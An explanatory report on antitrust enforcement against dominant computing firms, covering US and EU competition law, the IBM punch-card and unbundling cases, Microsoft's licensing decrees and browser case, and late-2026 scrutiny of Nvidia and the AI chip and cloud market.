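# Antitrust Enforcement Against Dominant Computing Firms, from IBM and Microsoft to AI Chips and Cloud

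## What antitrust law forbids, and who sells AI computing

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what firms may do to escape competition. It restricts the agreements they make with each other, how a dominant firm treats its rivals, and which companies they buy. The US government first used it against a computing company in 1932, when it sued IBM over the lease terms for its punch-card machines. Cases against Microsoft, Intel and Google followed. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had spent years investigating Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. That investigation was still open in October 2026.

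The three main US antitrust statutes date from 1890 and 1914. They forbid anticompetitive conduct in general terms and leave judges to decide case by case which conduct is illegal. Most of the working rules therefore come from court decisions, many of which don't involve computers.

### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade." The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guide to these laws. A literal reading would also outlaw ordinary business partnerships. Section 1 applies only to agreements between two or more parties. In 2005, for example, Samsung agreed to plead guilty to fixing memory chip prices with its competitors.

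Section 2 of the same act covers a firm acting alone and makes it unlawful to monopolize a market or try to. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that Microsoft had violated section 2 by the way it protected its Windows monopoly.

Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914 to deal with practices that the Sherman Act did not clearly cover. Section 3, codified as *Sale, etc., on agreement not to use goods of competitor* (2024), bars a seller from leasing or selling goods, or granting a discount, on condition that the buyer not use or deal in a competitor's goods, where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The Supreme Court held in 1936 that IBM had violated this section by leasing its machines only to customers who agreed to use IBM's cards in them. The section covers only "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities".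 A chip is plainly a commodity, but an hour of rented computing in a data centre looks much more like a service, so a complaint about a cloud company's contracts would normally have to rest on another statute.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition," which lets the government act before any harm has happened. Since 1976, companies planning large deals have had to notify the government in advance. In October 2026, the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face, which runs the site where developers publish and download open AI models, would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). No authority has found the deal unlawful.

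Section 5 of the FTC Act, also from 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition." Every Sherman Act violation is also a section 5 violation, and the section also covers some harmful practices that fit none of the older categories. Only the FTC can enforce it, and the FTC brings most of its conduct cases under it. In 2009 the FTC accused Intel of violating section 5 by shutting out rival chip makers, and Intel settled the next year without admitting a violation.

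European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but exempts those that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission used Article 101 in 2010 to fine nine memory chip makers a total of €331 million for fixing prices. Article 102 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had done this by selling Windows only with its own media player built in.

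### Monopoly by merit

Market power is the ability to charge more than competition would allow without losing so many customers that the increase is unprofitable. Many firms have a little of it. Monopoly power is a greater and lasting power to raise prices or exclude rivals. In a 2008 report on single-firm conduct, the Department of Justice described it as market power that is both substantial and durable. The department withdrew the report a year later because its new leadership thought it too lenient towards dominant firms, but this description of monopoly power only restated settled law.

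Barriers to entry make such power last. They include anything that stops a newcomer from entering the market and undercutting high prices. In computing, the barrier may be the cost of designing a chip and having it manufactured, or the years customers have spent writing software that runs only on one supplier's product.

Courts usually infer monopoly power from a firm's share of a defined market and from what protects that share, rather than measuring it directly. Where US courts have found monopoly power, the share has been at least 50% and typically much higher, according to a summary of the Department of Justice report, which calls a dominant share "only a starting point." Since 1991, the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a firm with a 50% share is dominant, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

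None of this is illegal in itself. According to the FTC's fact sheet on single-firm conduct, a US company may hold a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively. It breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. The usual reason, given in the 2008 report, is that the prospect of monopoly profit is part of why firms invest in better products, and they would develop fewer of them if the law took that profit away.

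The two routes to monopoly are hard to tell apart. In *Grinnell*, a 1966 case about burglar alarms, the Supreme Court distinguished the "willful acquisition or maintenance" of monopoly power from growth through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident. In *Making Sense of Monopolization*, Francis, a law professor who used to help run the FTC's competition bureau, argues that this definition makes no sense, because virtually every business willfully tries to take customers from its competitors by having a superior product. Francis seems right about the wording, but in practice judges look past it and ask whether the conduct shut rivals out and whether it had a legitimate business justification. The four-step balancing test from the Microsoft case puts those questions in order.

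US judges also worry especially about condemning lawful conduct by mistake. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*, a 2004 decision about a telephone company's duty to share its network, the Supreme Court warned that such mistakes can discourage the competition the law exists to protect. EU law is stricter. Dominance is lawful there too, but the EU courts hold that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to weaken competition further, and Article 102 covers unfairly high prices, which section 2 does not.

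### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, US courts condemn some agreements without examining their effect on the market, because agreements of that kind are so reliably harmful. The rule covers plain agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids. A prosecutor only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the FTC notes that the law allows no defence or justification.

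Almost everything else falls under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs the proven harm to competition against the proven benefits. Which rule applies often decides the case, because under the rule of reason the plaintiff needs a defined market, economic experts and evidence that buyers ended up worse off, and the defendant can justify its conduct.

### Tying

Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take a second one. Bundling is the looser term for selling products together, or more cheaply together than apart, and most bundles are harmless. A plaintiff who claims that a bundle is an unlawful tie has to prove four things, which the D.C. Circuit listed in the Microsoft appeal:

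1. There are two separate products. Since a 1984 Supreme Court case about a hospital and its anaesthetists, the test has been whether enough buyers want the second product on its own to make it worth selling separately.
2. The seller has market power in the first product, the tying product. The hospital in the 1984 case had about 30% of local patients, and the Supreme Court held that this was too little.
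3. The seller coerces buyers, leaving them no real choice but to take the second product, the tied one, from it as well.
4. The arrangement forecloses a substantial volume of sales of the second product to rivals.

In one FTC tying case, the only producer of a schizophrenia drug required patients to buy its blood-monitoring service along with the drug. Many other companies could have done the monitoring. The FTC alleged that the tie raised the price of treatment and kept those companies out, and the drug maker settled by agreeing not to obstruct them. The drug and the monitoring were clearly separate products. It is harder to tell whether a web browser and an operating system are separate, or a processor and a networking chip on the same circuit board.

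A seller can tie two products by contract, by offering the second only as part of a package, or by design. The Department of Justice calls a tie "technological" when a firm physically integrates two products or builds them to work badly with other firms' products. Technological ties trouble courts most, because any engineer who integrates two parts can give a technical reason for doing so.

Tying once fell under the per se rule, although, unusually for that rule, the plaintiff still had to prove market power. The FTC describes the law as changing, with lower courts moving towards the rule of reason. The biggest step was the Microsoft appeal, in which the D.C. Circuit applied the rule of reason to the tying of Microsoft's browser to Windows because judges had too little experience with integrated software to condemn it without examination. But the court limited that holding to platform software.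 It remains open whether a tie between two pieces of AI hardware would fall under the rule of reason or the per se rule, which a plaintiff would much prefer.

### Exclusive dealing

A firm engages in exclusive dealing when it uses a contract, payment or threat to keep a buyer or distributor from dealing with its rivals. Courts judge exclusive dealing under the rule of reason. The FTC considers most exclusive contracts beneficial because a dealer who sells only one brand has reason to learn it well and promote it. When the seller is a monopolist, the concern is that newcomers may be unable to reach customers. The FTC says this risk is greater when the contract is longer, covers more outlets and leaves fewer alternatives.

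Lawyers call the result foreclosure, meaning that rivals lose access to customers or distribution channels, and they usually measure it as a share of the market. If a chip maker's exclusive contracts cover server makers that buy 45% of all such chips, it has foreclosed 45% of the market. Foreclosing a substantial share, rather than the whole market, is enough, according to the National Law Review's account of an FTC case against Invibio, a maker of plastic for medical implants. The D.C. Circuit put the usual threshold under section 1 at roughly 40% or 50%, and added that a monopolist may break section 2 by foreclosing less.

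A discount can create exclusivity even without a written requirement. In the Invibio case, the FTC's order also barred discounts tied to a customer's share of purchases where these would have worked as exclusivity. A discount that depends on the buyer getting all or most of what it needs from one seller is called a loyalty rebate. Loyalty rebates are hard to judge because buyers like low prices. In Europe, the argument is often about the as-efficient-competitor test, a calculation of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the offer without losing money.

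A single case can involve both tying and exclusive dealing. According to the textbook publisher OpenStax, the US government argued that Microsoft threatened to withhold Windows from computer makers unless they left the rival Netscape browser off their machines. That is an allegation of exclusive dealing. The government also accused Microsoft of tying its own browser to Windows.

### Who brings cases, and what can follow

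The Justice Department and the FTC enforce the federal antitrust laws, and they consult each other before opening an investigation so they don't duplicate work. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. But private businesses and individuals file most US antitrust suits. They can recover three times the damage they prove and can ask a court to stop the conduct.

Announcements from these bodies carry very different weight. In an investigation, an agency is still gathering information. The FTC generally keeps its investigations non-public, so outsiders often learn of them from the press. A complaint makes allegations that the agency must still prove. Many matters end in a settlement, called a consent order if the FTC issues it and a consent decree if a court enters it at the Justice Department's request. The company accepts limits on its conduct, usually without admitting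 wrongdoing. Only a judgment or a final agency decision establishes that the company broke the law, and the company can appeal.

Individuals convicted under the Sherman Act face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. But only the Justice Department can prosecute, and under its manual it generally reserves criminal charges in section 1 cases for per se offences among competitors, such as price fixing. A dominant firm accused of tying can expect a civil case, in which the government cannot impose a fine for the violation itself. Instead, it asks the court to order changes to the firm's conduct or, very rarely, a breakup.

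The European Commission, by contrast, investigates, decides and fines on its own authority, and companies can appeal its decisions to the EU courts. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, order changes in conduct and, as a last resort, order a break-up, but it cannot send anyone to prison. National authorities such as France's Autorité de la concurrence apply the same two articles, and victims can sue for their actual losses in national courts. Britain, which is outside the EU, has a similar law that its Competition and Markets Authority enforces.

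### The AI supply chain in late 2026

The present inquiries concern a chain of sellers that starts with the designers of AI accelerators, chips that carry out the many parallel calculations behind AI models. The research group Epoch AI tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI notes that Google designs its chips with Broadcom, a long-standing partner, and Amazon designs its chips with support from Marvell and Alchip.

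Nvidia holds roughly 90% of the accelerator market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, more than doubled its quarterly data-centre revenue to $6.7 billion but was still far behind. A 90% share is well above what any US court has required to find monopoly power. But Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, because of chips it designed itself. Those chips hardly count if the market consists of chips that customers can buy, but Nvidia's share falls if the market includes chips that a cloud company builds for itself and rents out by the hour. A court would have to choose between these definitions, and both sides would spend heavily to argue for theirs.

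Server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, come next. These original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) build machines from other firms' chips and software. They sell to cloud companies and to companies that run their own data centres, though the largest cloud companies also design servers themselves. Those few large buyers matter a great deal to any chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

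Cloud companies rent out computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's latest worldwide shares for a market worth $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The shares cover all cloud infrastructure, not just AI.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
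| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

No cloud company has close to 50% of the market, and Amazon's share fell three percentage points in a year as competitors grew faster. A monopolization case based only on cloud share would be hard to win in a US court, so a complainant has more reason to look for market power in a related product, such as business software that customers cannot easily give up.

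Neoclouds are a newer group of smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, with 2% of the whole cloud market. The last link in the chain is the AI developer, which needs this computing to train and run its models. Some companies now have more than one of these roles. Anthropic, a developer, now also has 2% of the cloud market in the same figures, and SpaceX has 3% after buying the developer xAI. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and builds models, so it competes with both Nvidia and the AI developers that rent its machines.

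## IBM's bundles and the first Microsoft settlement, 1936 to 1998

Before electronic computers, large organisations kept accounts and statistics on machines that read holes punched in cards. IBM leased these machines, and a lease ended if the customer used cards IBM had not made. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), IBM sold 3 billion cards a year, 81% of the total, at a substantial profit. Its one remaining competitor, Remington Rand, used the same kind of lease, and the two companies had agreed not to sell cards to each other's customers.

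They gave up that agreement when the government sued, but IBM defended its leases all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. The leases required customers to use IBM's cards but didn't mention competitors. The Court held that this had the same effect as banning competitors' cards, because the cards had no use outside the machines. IBM also cited its patents, but section 3 of the Clayton Act applies to machines "whether patented or unpatented".

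IBM's better argument was that defective cards could damage its reputation. A card that was slightly too thick, or had a speck of carbon on it, could produce a wrong total, and the customer might blame the machine. The Court accepted that the cards had to be precise, but IBM had conceded that other manufacturers could make them, and the federal government was already making its own and using them in IBM's machines. IBM could protect its reputation by requiring customers to use cards that met a specification, whoever made them.

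The government's special lease let it use its own cards in exchange for 15% more rent. Based on IBM's average receipts, 15% of machine rent was about $1.46 million a year, compared with card sales of about $3.19 million. The Court calculated that the surcharge was worth paying only if a customer could make cards for less than 55% of IBM's price. A surcharge like that keeps out most rivals without banning them, and the decree against IBM prohibited it along with the outright tie.

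### The 1956 consent decree

The government sued IBM again in 1952, this time under the Sherman Act. IBM denied the allegations and settled in January 1956, before any witness had testified. *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1956) sets out the terms. IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, on comparable terms. It had to sell spare parts to independent repairers and train them, and to license its patents to anyone who asked, in most cases for a reasonable royalty. It had to move its business of processing other companies' data into a separate company with its own name and staff. If IBM still had more than half of the country's card-making capacity after seven years, it had to sell the excess, unless it could convince the court that this was unnecessary.

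As a result, independent firms grew up that leased, traded and repaired IBM machines, according to the computer journalist Hesh Wiener. But the economist Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, points out that Thomas Watson Jr., who took over IBM that year, regarded the decree as a victory. The term that seemed most important at the time concerned punched cards, which Watson expected electronic computers to replace. The decree also covered electronic computers, and most of it was still in force in 1994, when IBM asked to be released from what remained, according to the Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines*.

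### Pricing software separately

In the 1960s IBM charged a single price for a mainframe, the large computer of the day, together with its software and the help of IBM's programmers. A firm that sold only software had to compete with software that customers thought of as free. IBM announced in December 1968 that it would change this practice, and on 23 June 1969 it priced 17 programs separately, a step known as unbundling.

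IBM cut its hardware prices by only 3% in return, which caused an uproar. It also kept including its operating systems, the software that runs the machine itself, in the hardware price. Hugh Williams, a member of the task force that planned the change, explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that IBM held that a computer could not run without an operating system, and that a free market in operating systems would be disastrous for hardware sales. So the unbundling opened the market for programming languages and applications such as accounting programs, but IBM's customers still paid for its operating system whether they wanted it or not.

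### The suit of 1969

The government filed its third suit on 17 January 1969, after IBM's announcement but before the new prices took effect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) summarises the allegations. IBM had allegedly bundled software with hardware and given software services away to protect its share of the computer market. It was also accused of building "fighting machines", on which it expected unusually low profits, to take sales from particular rivals, and of announcing products long before it could deliver them so that customers would wait instead of buying from someone else. The government wanted the court to break IBM up.

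The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. Tim Wu, in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), reports that one government witness testified for more than six months and that IBM called 856 witnesses. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, dropped the case as "without merit", so no court ever ruled on the allegations. Baxter conceded that IBM might hold a monopoly, but called the evidence of unlawful practices "very, very weak" and said IBM had obtained its large share legally.

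Many antitrust lawyers concluded that the case was a waste. The legal scholar Robert Bork called it the Antitrust Division's Vietnam. Wu, a law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, agrees that the government ran the case badly but argues that the case restrained IBM while new industries were forming. Most of the evidence for that restraint concerns unbundling. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, thought the software bundle was a glaring violation and expected to lose if IBM had to defend it. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, remembered similar advice that tying by a monopolist was illegal per se. Williams said that IBM unbundled mainly to avoid a Justice Department suit and would otherwise have waited another five years.

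Langlois replies that IBM would have unbundled anyway, and quotes Humphrey's memoir, which cites both competition and the antitrust threat as reasons. Programming made up a growing share of IBM's costs. Rivals had also begun selling equipment that plugged into IBM's computers and ran IBM's software, and IBM could not charge for that software while it was included in the hardware price. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) also concludes that IBM would probably have unbundled without the suit, because computer companies have bundled and unbundled products throughout the industry's history.

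These accounts are more compatible than their authors suggest. IBM had commercial reasons to unbundle eventually, and the antitrust threat made it act sooner, perhaps by five years, as Williams guessed. But IBM decided to unbundle before the government filed its complaint, in response to the prospect of that suit and to a private one that the computer maker Control Data had brought in 1968. Unbundling therefore does little to justify the 13 years of litigation that followed. Wu answers that the pending case kept IBM from bundling its software again, which is plausible but hard to test.

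The case changed how IBM worked. Its lawyers decided what executives could say in meetings, and its developers could not buy competitors' machines to study them. Wu thinks this caution also shaped the IBM personal computer. IBM licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a tiny company, and left Microsoft free to sell the same system to other manufacturers, whose cheaper copies of the PC soon took most of the market. Langlois instead blames IBM's culture, saying the company couldn't imagine that a hobbyist's machine would threaten its mainframes. IBM made the deal in 1980, during the trial, so fear of the case may have played a part. But the evidence for this is weaker than it is for unbundling, and the head of the project said IBM bought so much from outside for speed.

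### Microsoft's per-processor licences

Microsoft's MS-DOS became the standard operating system for personal computers. By 1993 it made up about 79% of the operating systems sold to PC makers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*, which explained the government's case in July 1994. IBM's version of MS-DOS had 13%, and DR-DOS, a rival sold by the software company Novell, had 3%.

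From 1988 Microsoft persuaded many OEMs to sign per-processor licences. An OEM with such a licence paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped with a given type of processor, such as Intel's 386, rather than for each copy it installed, as under an ordinary per-copy licence. It paid even if the computer carried another company's operating system or none.

Suppose a PC maker ships 1,000 machines and is thinking of putting a rival operating system on 200 of them. Microsoft charges $15 a machine and the rival charges $10 (both prices are invented).

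| Arrangement | Paid to Microsoft | Paid to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system on all 1,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Rival on 200, per-copy licence | $12,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Rival on 200, per-processor licence | $15,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 |

With a per-copy licence, the OEM saves $1,000 by using the cheaper system. With a per-processor licence, it pays for both systems on those 200 machines, so switching adds $2,000 to its costs. Even if the rival gave its system away, the OEM would save nothing by switching. At its current price, the rival can win the order only if customers will pay at least $10 more for a PC with its system than for one with Microsoft's.

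OEMs still had a reason to sign. Their profit margins were thin, they needed MS-DOS for most of their machines, and they wanted the lowest price they could get. An OEM that planned to install MS-DOS on every machine lost nothing by signing. The agreements harmed rival software companies and buyers who might have preferred another system.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its *Complaint* of 15 July 1994 that these licences violated sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. Using Microsoft's estimates, it calculated that per-processor licences made up 60% of MS-DOS sales to PC makers in the 1993 financial year, up from 20% four years earlier, and 43% of Windows sales. Since MS-DOS had about 79% of the market, 60% of its sales works out at roughly 47% of all operating systems sold to PC makers, which is within the 40% to 50% range that courts usually look for in an exclusive dealing case.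 The government did not have to prove that figure, because Microsoft settled the same day.

It also objected to two other terms. Many licences ran for three years or more, often longer than an operating system stayed on the market. Many also required a minimum payment from the OEM. An OEM that had not used up its minimum could carry the balance into a new contract, but risked losing the money if it left.

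### The decree of 1995

The Justice Department had negotiated the settlement jointly with the European Commission, which accepted parallel commitments from Microsoft. A district judge refused to approve it in February 1995. Both sides appealed and won, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1995) took effect that August. Microsoft admitted nothing. For six and a half years, the decree imposed these rules on its licences for MS-DOS, Windows and their successors:

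- Microsoft could not use per-processor licences, minimum commitments or lump-sum prices.
- A licence could last one year, and the OEM could choose to renew it for one more.
- Microsoft could charge by the copy or by the computer model. An OEM could take a machine out of a per-model licence simply by giving it a new model name or number.
- Microsoft could not forbid an OEM to sell rival systems, or make a licence conditional on the OEM taking another product.

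Under these rules, the OEM in the example gives its 200 machines a new model number and pays Microsoft for the other 800. The decree did not restrict volume discounts. The U.S. Department of Justice recognised that a monopolist could design a discount that pushed buyers to get nearly everything from it, but had no evidence that Microsoft had done so. The decree also did not compensate rivals for the sales they had lost since 1988.

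### The ruling on integrated products

The decree barred Microsoft from making one licence conditional on another product, with an exception for "developing integrated products". Microsoft required OEMs that licensed Windows 95 to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, as well. In October 1997 the government asked the district court to hold Microsoft in contempt of the decree. The judge found the wording too ambiguous for a contempt finding, but ordered Microsoft to stop requiring the browser while the case continued.

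In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (June 1998), a divided D.C. Circuit reversed the order, partly because the judge had not notified Microsoft before issuing it. The court then considered what "integrated" meant in the decree. The clause containing the word dated from a complaint by Novell that Microsoft was using Windows 3.11, then a separate graphical program, to sell MS-DOS, so it had to prohibit tying those two products. But the decree also expressly treated Windows 95 as one product, although it combined the functions of both. The court rejected both sides' interpretations because neither fit both cases.

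The court's own test had two parts. First, buyers could not be able to create the same combination themselves from separate products, so selling two disks in one box would fail. Second, the combination had to offer some benefit over the separate products. A company could not "bolt" two programs together solely to exclude a rival, for example by rigging Windows to crash if someone deleted the browser. But Microsoft needed only "a plausible claim" of some advantage, and judges were not to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

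Internet Explorer easily passed the court's test on the limited evidence then available. Other programs could use its code to display web pages without opening a separate browser, and Windows used the same code to show previews of files. A computer maker could not have provided these features by installing a separate browser. Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in part, would have asked whether the benefits were large enough to justify extending Microsoft's monopoly into another market. The majority thought courts could not make that comparison predictably.

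Microsoft (1998) announced that the ruling had effectively rejected the claim that Windows and Internet Explorer were separate products, but that was true only under the consent decree. The D.C. Circuit had interpreted the decree much as it would a contract, by asking what the two sides had agreed, and it called its interpretation tentative. It expressly left open whether the same test should apply in antitrust law generally, and both sides accepted that the government could still sue over the browser under the Sherman Act. The government had already done so five weeks before the ruling, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1998) began the browser case.

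## United States v. Microsoft, 1998 to 2001

In May 1998 the federal government and a group of states accused Microsoft of four violations of the Sherman Act. Nearly all the evidence concerned Microsoft's campaign against Netscape Navigator, then the leading web browser. The district court in Washington moved fast, allowing each side 12 main witnesses and opening the trial in October. It sat for 76 days without a jury. In April 2000 the judge ruled against Microsoft on three of the four charges, and in June he ordered the company split in two. Microsoft appealed, and seven judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Their decision came three years after the complaint, whereas the last IBM suit had run for 13 years without a ruling.

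| Charge | District court, April 2000 | Appeal, June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the Windows monopoly (section 2) | Violation | Upheld for most of the conduct |
| Attempting to monopolize browsers (section 2) | Violation | Reversed |
| Tying Internet Explorer to Windows (section 1) | Violation under the per se rule | Sent back for a decision under the rule of reason |
| Exclusive dealing (section 1) | No violation | Government did not appeal |

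### Why a browser threatened Windows

Programs use the functions of an operating system through application programming interfaces, or APIs. A developer who wants to draw a box on the screen can call the Windows API for boxes instead of writing that code. Windows had thousands of APIs, and every other operating system had different ones, so moving a program to another system was slow and expensive.

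Most buyers wanted an operating system with plenty of programs, and most developers wrote for the system with the most buyers. This created a barrier to entry that would have protected Windows even against a better product. More than 70,000 applications ran on Windows, while OS/2, a rival system from IBM, had about 2,500 at its peak. Microsoft objected that no customer needs 70,000 programs, but the trial judge had found that buyers like to choose among several programs of each kind, including kinds they may only want later, and to know that new versions will come out promptly for their machine.

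Middleware is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers developers its own APIs. Navigator was middleware, and so was Java, a programming language and set of tools from Sun Microsystems. Both ran on several operating systems. A program that used only Navigator's APIs would have run on any computer with Navigator, whatever its operating system. With enough such programs, customers could have chosen an operating system on price and quality alone, and Windows would have lost its protection from rival operating systems.

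Neither product was close to that point. Both offered too few APIs to support a popular application, and developers would write for them only if many people used them. Browser usage was therefore crucial. Java depended on it too, because Netscape had agreed in May 1995 to include Sun's Java software with every copy of Navigator. The government argued that Microsoft, which gave its browser away, fought for browser share to protect its operating system monopoly.

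### The market and Microsoft's share

The trial judge defined the market as operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs worldwide and found that Microsoft had more than 95% of it. Adding Apple's Mac OS would still have left Microsoft above 80%. Microsoft argued that this market was far too narrow and should also include the Mac, handheld devices, websites that ran software for their visitors, and middleware.

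The D.C. Circuit asked whether customers would soon switch to any of these if Windows became substantially more expensive. A Windows user who moved to the Mac had to buy a new computer and new programs, learn the system and convert old files. Most people who bought a handheld device kept their PC. Microsoft barely contested these findings, so the court easily rejected its appeal on this point.

Microsoft had a better argument about middleware, which was that the government could not call Navigator a threat to Windows while leaving it out of the market in which Windows competed. The court saw no contradiction. A market includes only the products that customers can substitute now or fairly soon, and Navigator was several years from being a substitute for Windows. But section 2 also protects products that are not yet substitutes, because otherwise a monopolist could destroy new rivals without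 liability before they became substitutes.

Microsoft also argued that market share means little in software, where a new product can displace the leader within a few years. It asked the court to look at its behaviour instead, and pointed out that it charged little for Windows and spent about 17% of its revenue on research and development. The judges replied that a monopolist may have good reasons to do both. They gave more weight to the finding that Microsoft had set the price of Windows without considering what its rivals charged. They accepted that Windows might have won its position by being better, but the case was about how Microsoft had kept that position.

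### The four-step test

To tell exclusion from hard competition, the D.C. Circuit drew on a century of decisions and set out an order of proof:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the monopolist's conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to one or more competitors is not enough.
2. The monopolist can then offer a procompetitive justification, such as greater efficiency or a more attractive product. This has to be a genuine reason rather than a pretext.
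3. The plaintiff can try to rebut the justification.
4. If the justification stands, the plaintiff must prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Courts use a similar balancing approach under the rule of reason in section 1 cases. Evidence of intent counts only where it helps a judge understand the likely effect of the conduct. The government had many hostile Microsoft emails, but under this test they could only support a finding of harm that also rested on other evidence.

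Commentators pay the most attention to the fourth step because it requires judges to compare things that are hard to measure, but it played little part in this case. Microsoft offered no procompetitive reason for most of its conduct, so it usually lost at the second step. The court weighed a benefit against a harm only once, in a single sentence about one term of the Windows licence.

### Limits on computer makers

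The two cheap ways to get a browser to users were for OEMs to install it on new PCs and for internet access providers to include it with their sign-up software. Microsoft's licences made it hard for OEMs to install Navigator.

OEMs could not remove any icons, folders or Start menu entries from Windows, including those for Internet Explorer. They could still add Navigator, but then beginners would see two browser icons and some would call the helpline to ask which to use. Support calls were very expensive for companies in such a competitive business. Microsoft denied that two icons confused anyone, and executives from Apple and IBM, which both installed more than one browser, said they knew of no such confusion. But Microsoft had told OEMs in presentations that one icon per category would be less confusing.

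The licences also banned changes to the start-up sequence that customers saw when they first turned on a PC. Many OEMs had used it to offer a choice of internet access providers, many of which supplied Navigator. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, had complained in an email that OEMs were displaying rival offers "in a FAR more prominent way" than Microsoft's. Microsoft did not deny that this ban reduced competition with its browser.

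A third group of terms covered the look of the desktop. OEMs could not add icons of a different size or shape, promote other brands through a Windows feature called Active Desktop, or have another interface start automatically in place of the desktop. These terms harmed competition because they kept OEMs from promoting rival browsers, which kept developers writing for Windows. Hewlett-Packard wrote to Microsoft that 33% of its support calls came from faults in Microsoft's product or confusion about it, and that it would have chosen another supplier if there had been one. The judges noted that unhappy customers do not prove harm to competition.

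Microsoft's main defence was that copyright gave it an unlimited right to license its own software. The D.C. Circuit said this argument "borders upon the frivolous" and compared it to claiming that people cannot be liable for how they use a baseball bat if they own it. Microsoft also said that OEMs' changes made Windows less stable and consistent, but it had almost no evidence, and moving an icon does not alter the underlying code. Finally, it said that Netscape could still reach users in other ways. The court answered that Microsoft had closed off the cost-efficient ones, which was enough to make its conduct anticompetitive.

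Microsoft did win on automatically launched interfaces. Some OEMs had written programs that replaced the Windows desktop as soon as the PC started, so the customer never saw it. The judges considered this a drastic alteration of Microsoft's copyrighted work and thought preventing it outweighed the marginal harm to competition. All the other restrictions violated section 2.

### Building the browser into Windows

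Microsoft's executives did not expect the licence terms alone to reverse Navigator's lead, so in late 1995 or early 1996 they decided to also make Internet Explorer more tightly bound to Windows at a technical level.

The same appeals court had considered a similar question in 1998, when it interpreted the consent decree and required only a plausible claim that integration had some advantage. In 2001 the judges still warned that courts should be very sceptical of claims that a new design harms competition. Firms often make products that don't work with their rivals', and penalising a monopolist for doing so would discourage some innovation. But the judges said the 1998 opinion was inconsistent with antitrust law to the extent that the court had disclaimed any ability to judge high-tech design. They then assessed three design choices separately.

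Windows 95 let users remove Internet Explorer through its Add/Remove Programs tool, but Microsoft took that option out of Windows 98. It also put browsing code in the same files as operating system code, so deleting the browser's files would cripple Windows. Both choices discouraged OEMs from installing Navigator, because they would have had to test and support two browsers. Microsoft denied that it had mixed the code. Its expert testified that the same lines served both purposes, but government experts contradicted this and the trial judge believed them. Microsoft praised integration in general but never explained what customers gained from losing the removal option or from the mixed code, and both choices were unlawful.

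The third choice was to have Windows 98 sometimes open Internet Explorer even if the user had picked another browser. Microsoft gave specific reasons for this choice, such as the Windows help system's reliance on components that Navigator did not support. The government did not rebut them on appeal, so Microsoft won this point. The result shows how much the test depends on the arguments the parties present, since the override may have annoyed Navigator users more than the missing menu entry did.

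### Internet access providers and the section 2 threshold

Microsoft gave hundreds of internet access providers Internet Explorer and a kit for customising it for free, and paid some of them for each customer they signed up with the browser. The trial judge condemned all of this, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him because antitrust law lets even a monopolist offer an attractive price, including one below zero, except in rare cases of predatory pricing. The government had argued at trial that Microsoft could recover its losses on the browser through continued profits from Windows, but the judge did not adopt that theory and the government did not pursue it on appeal.

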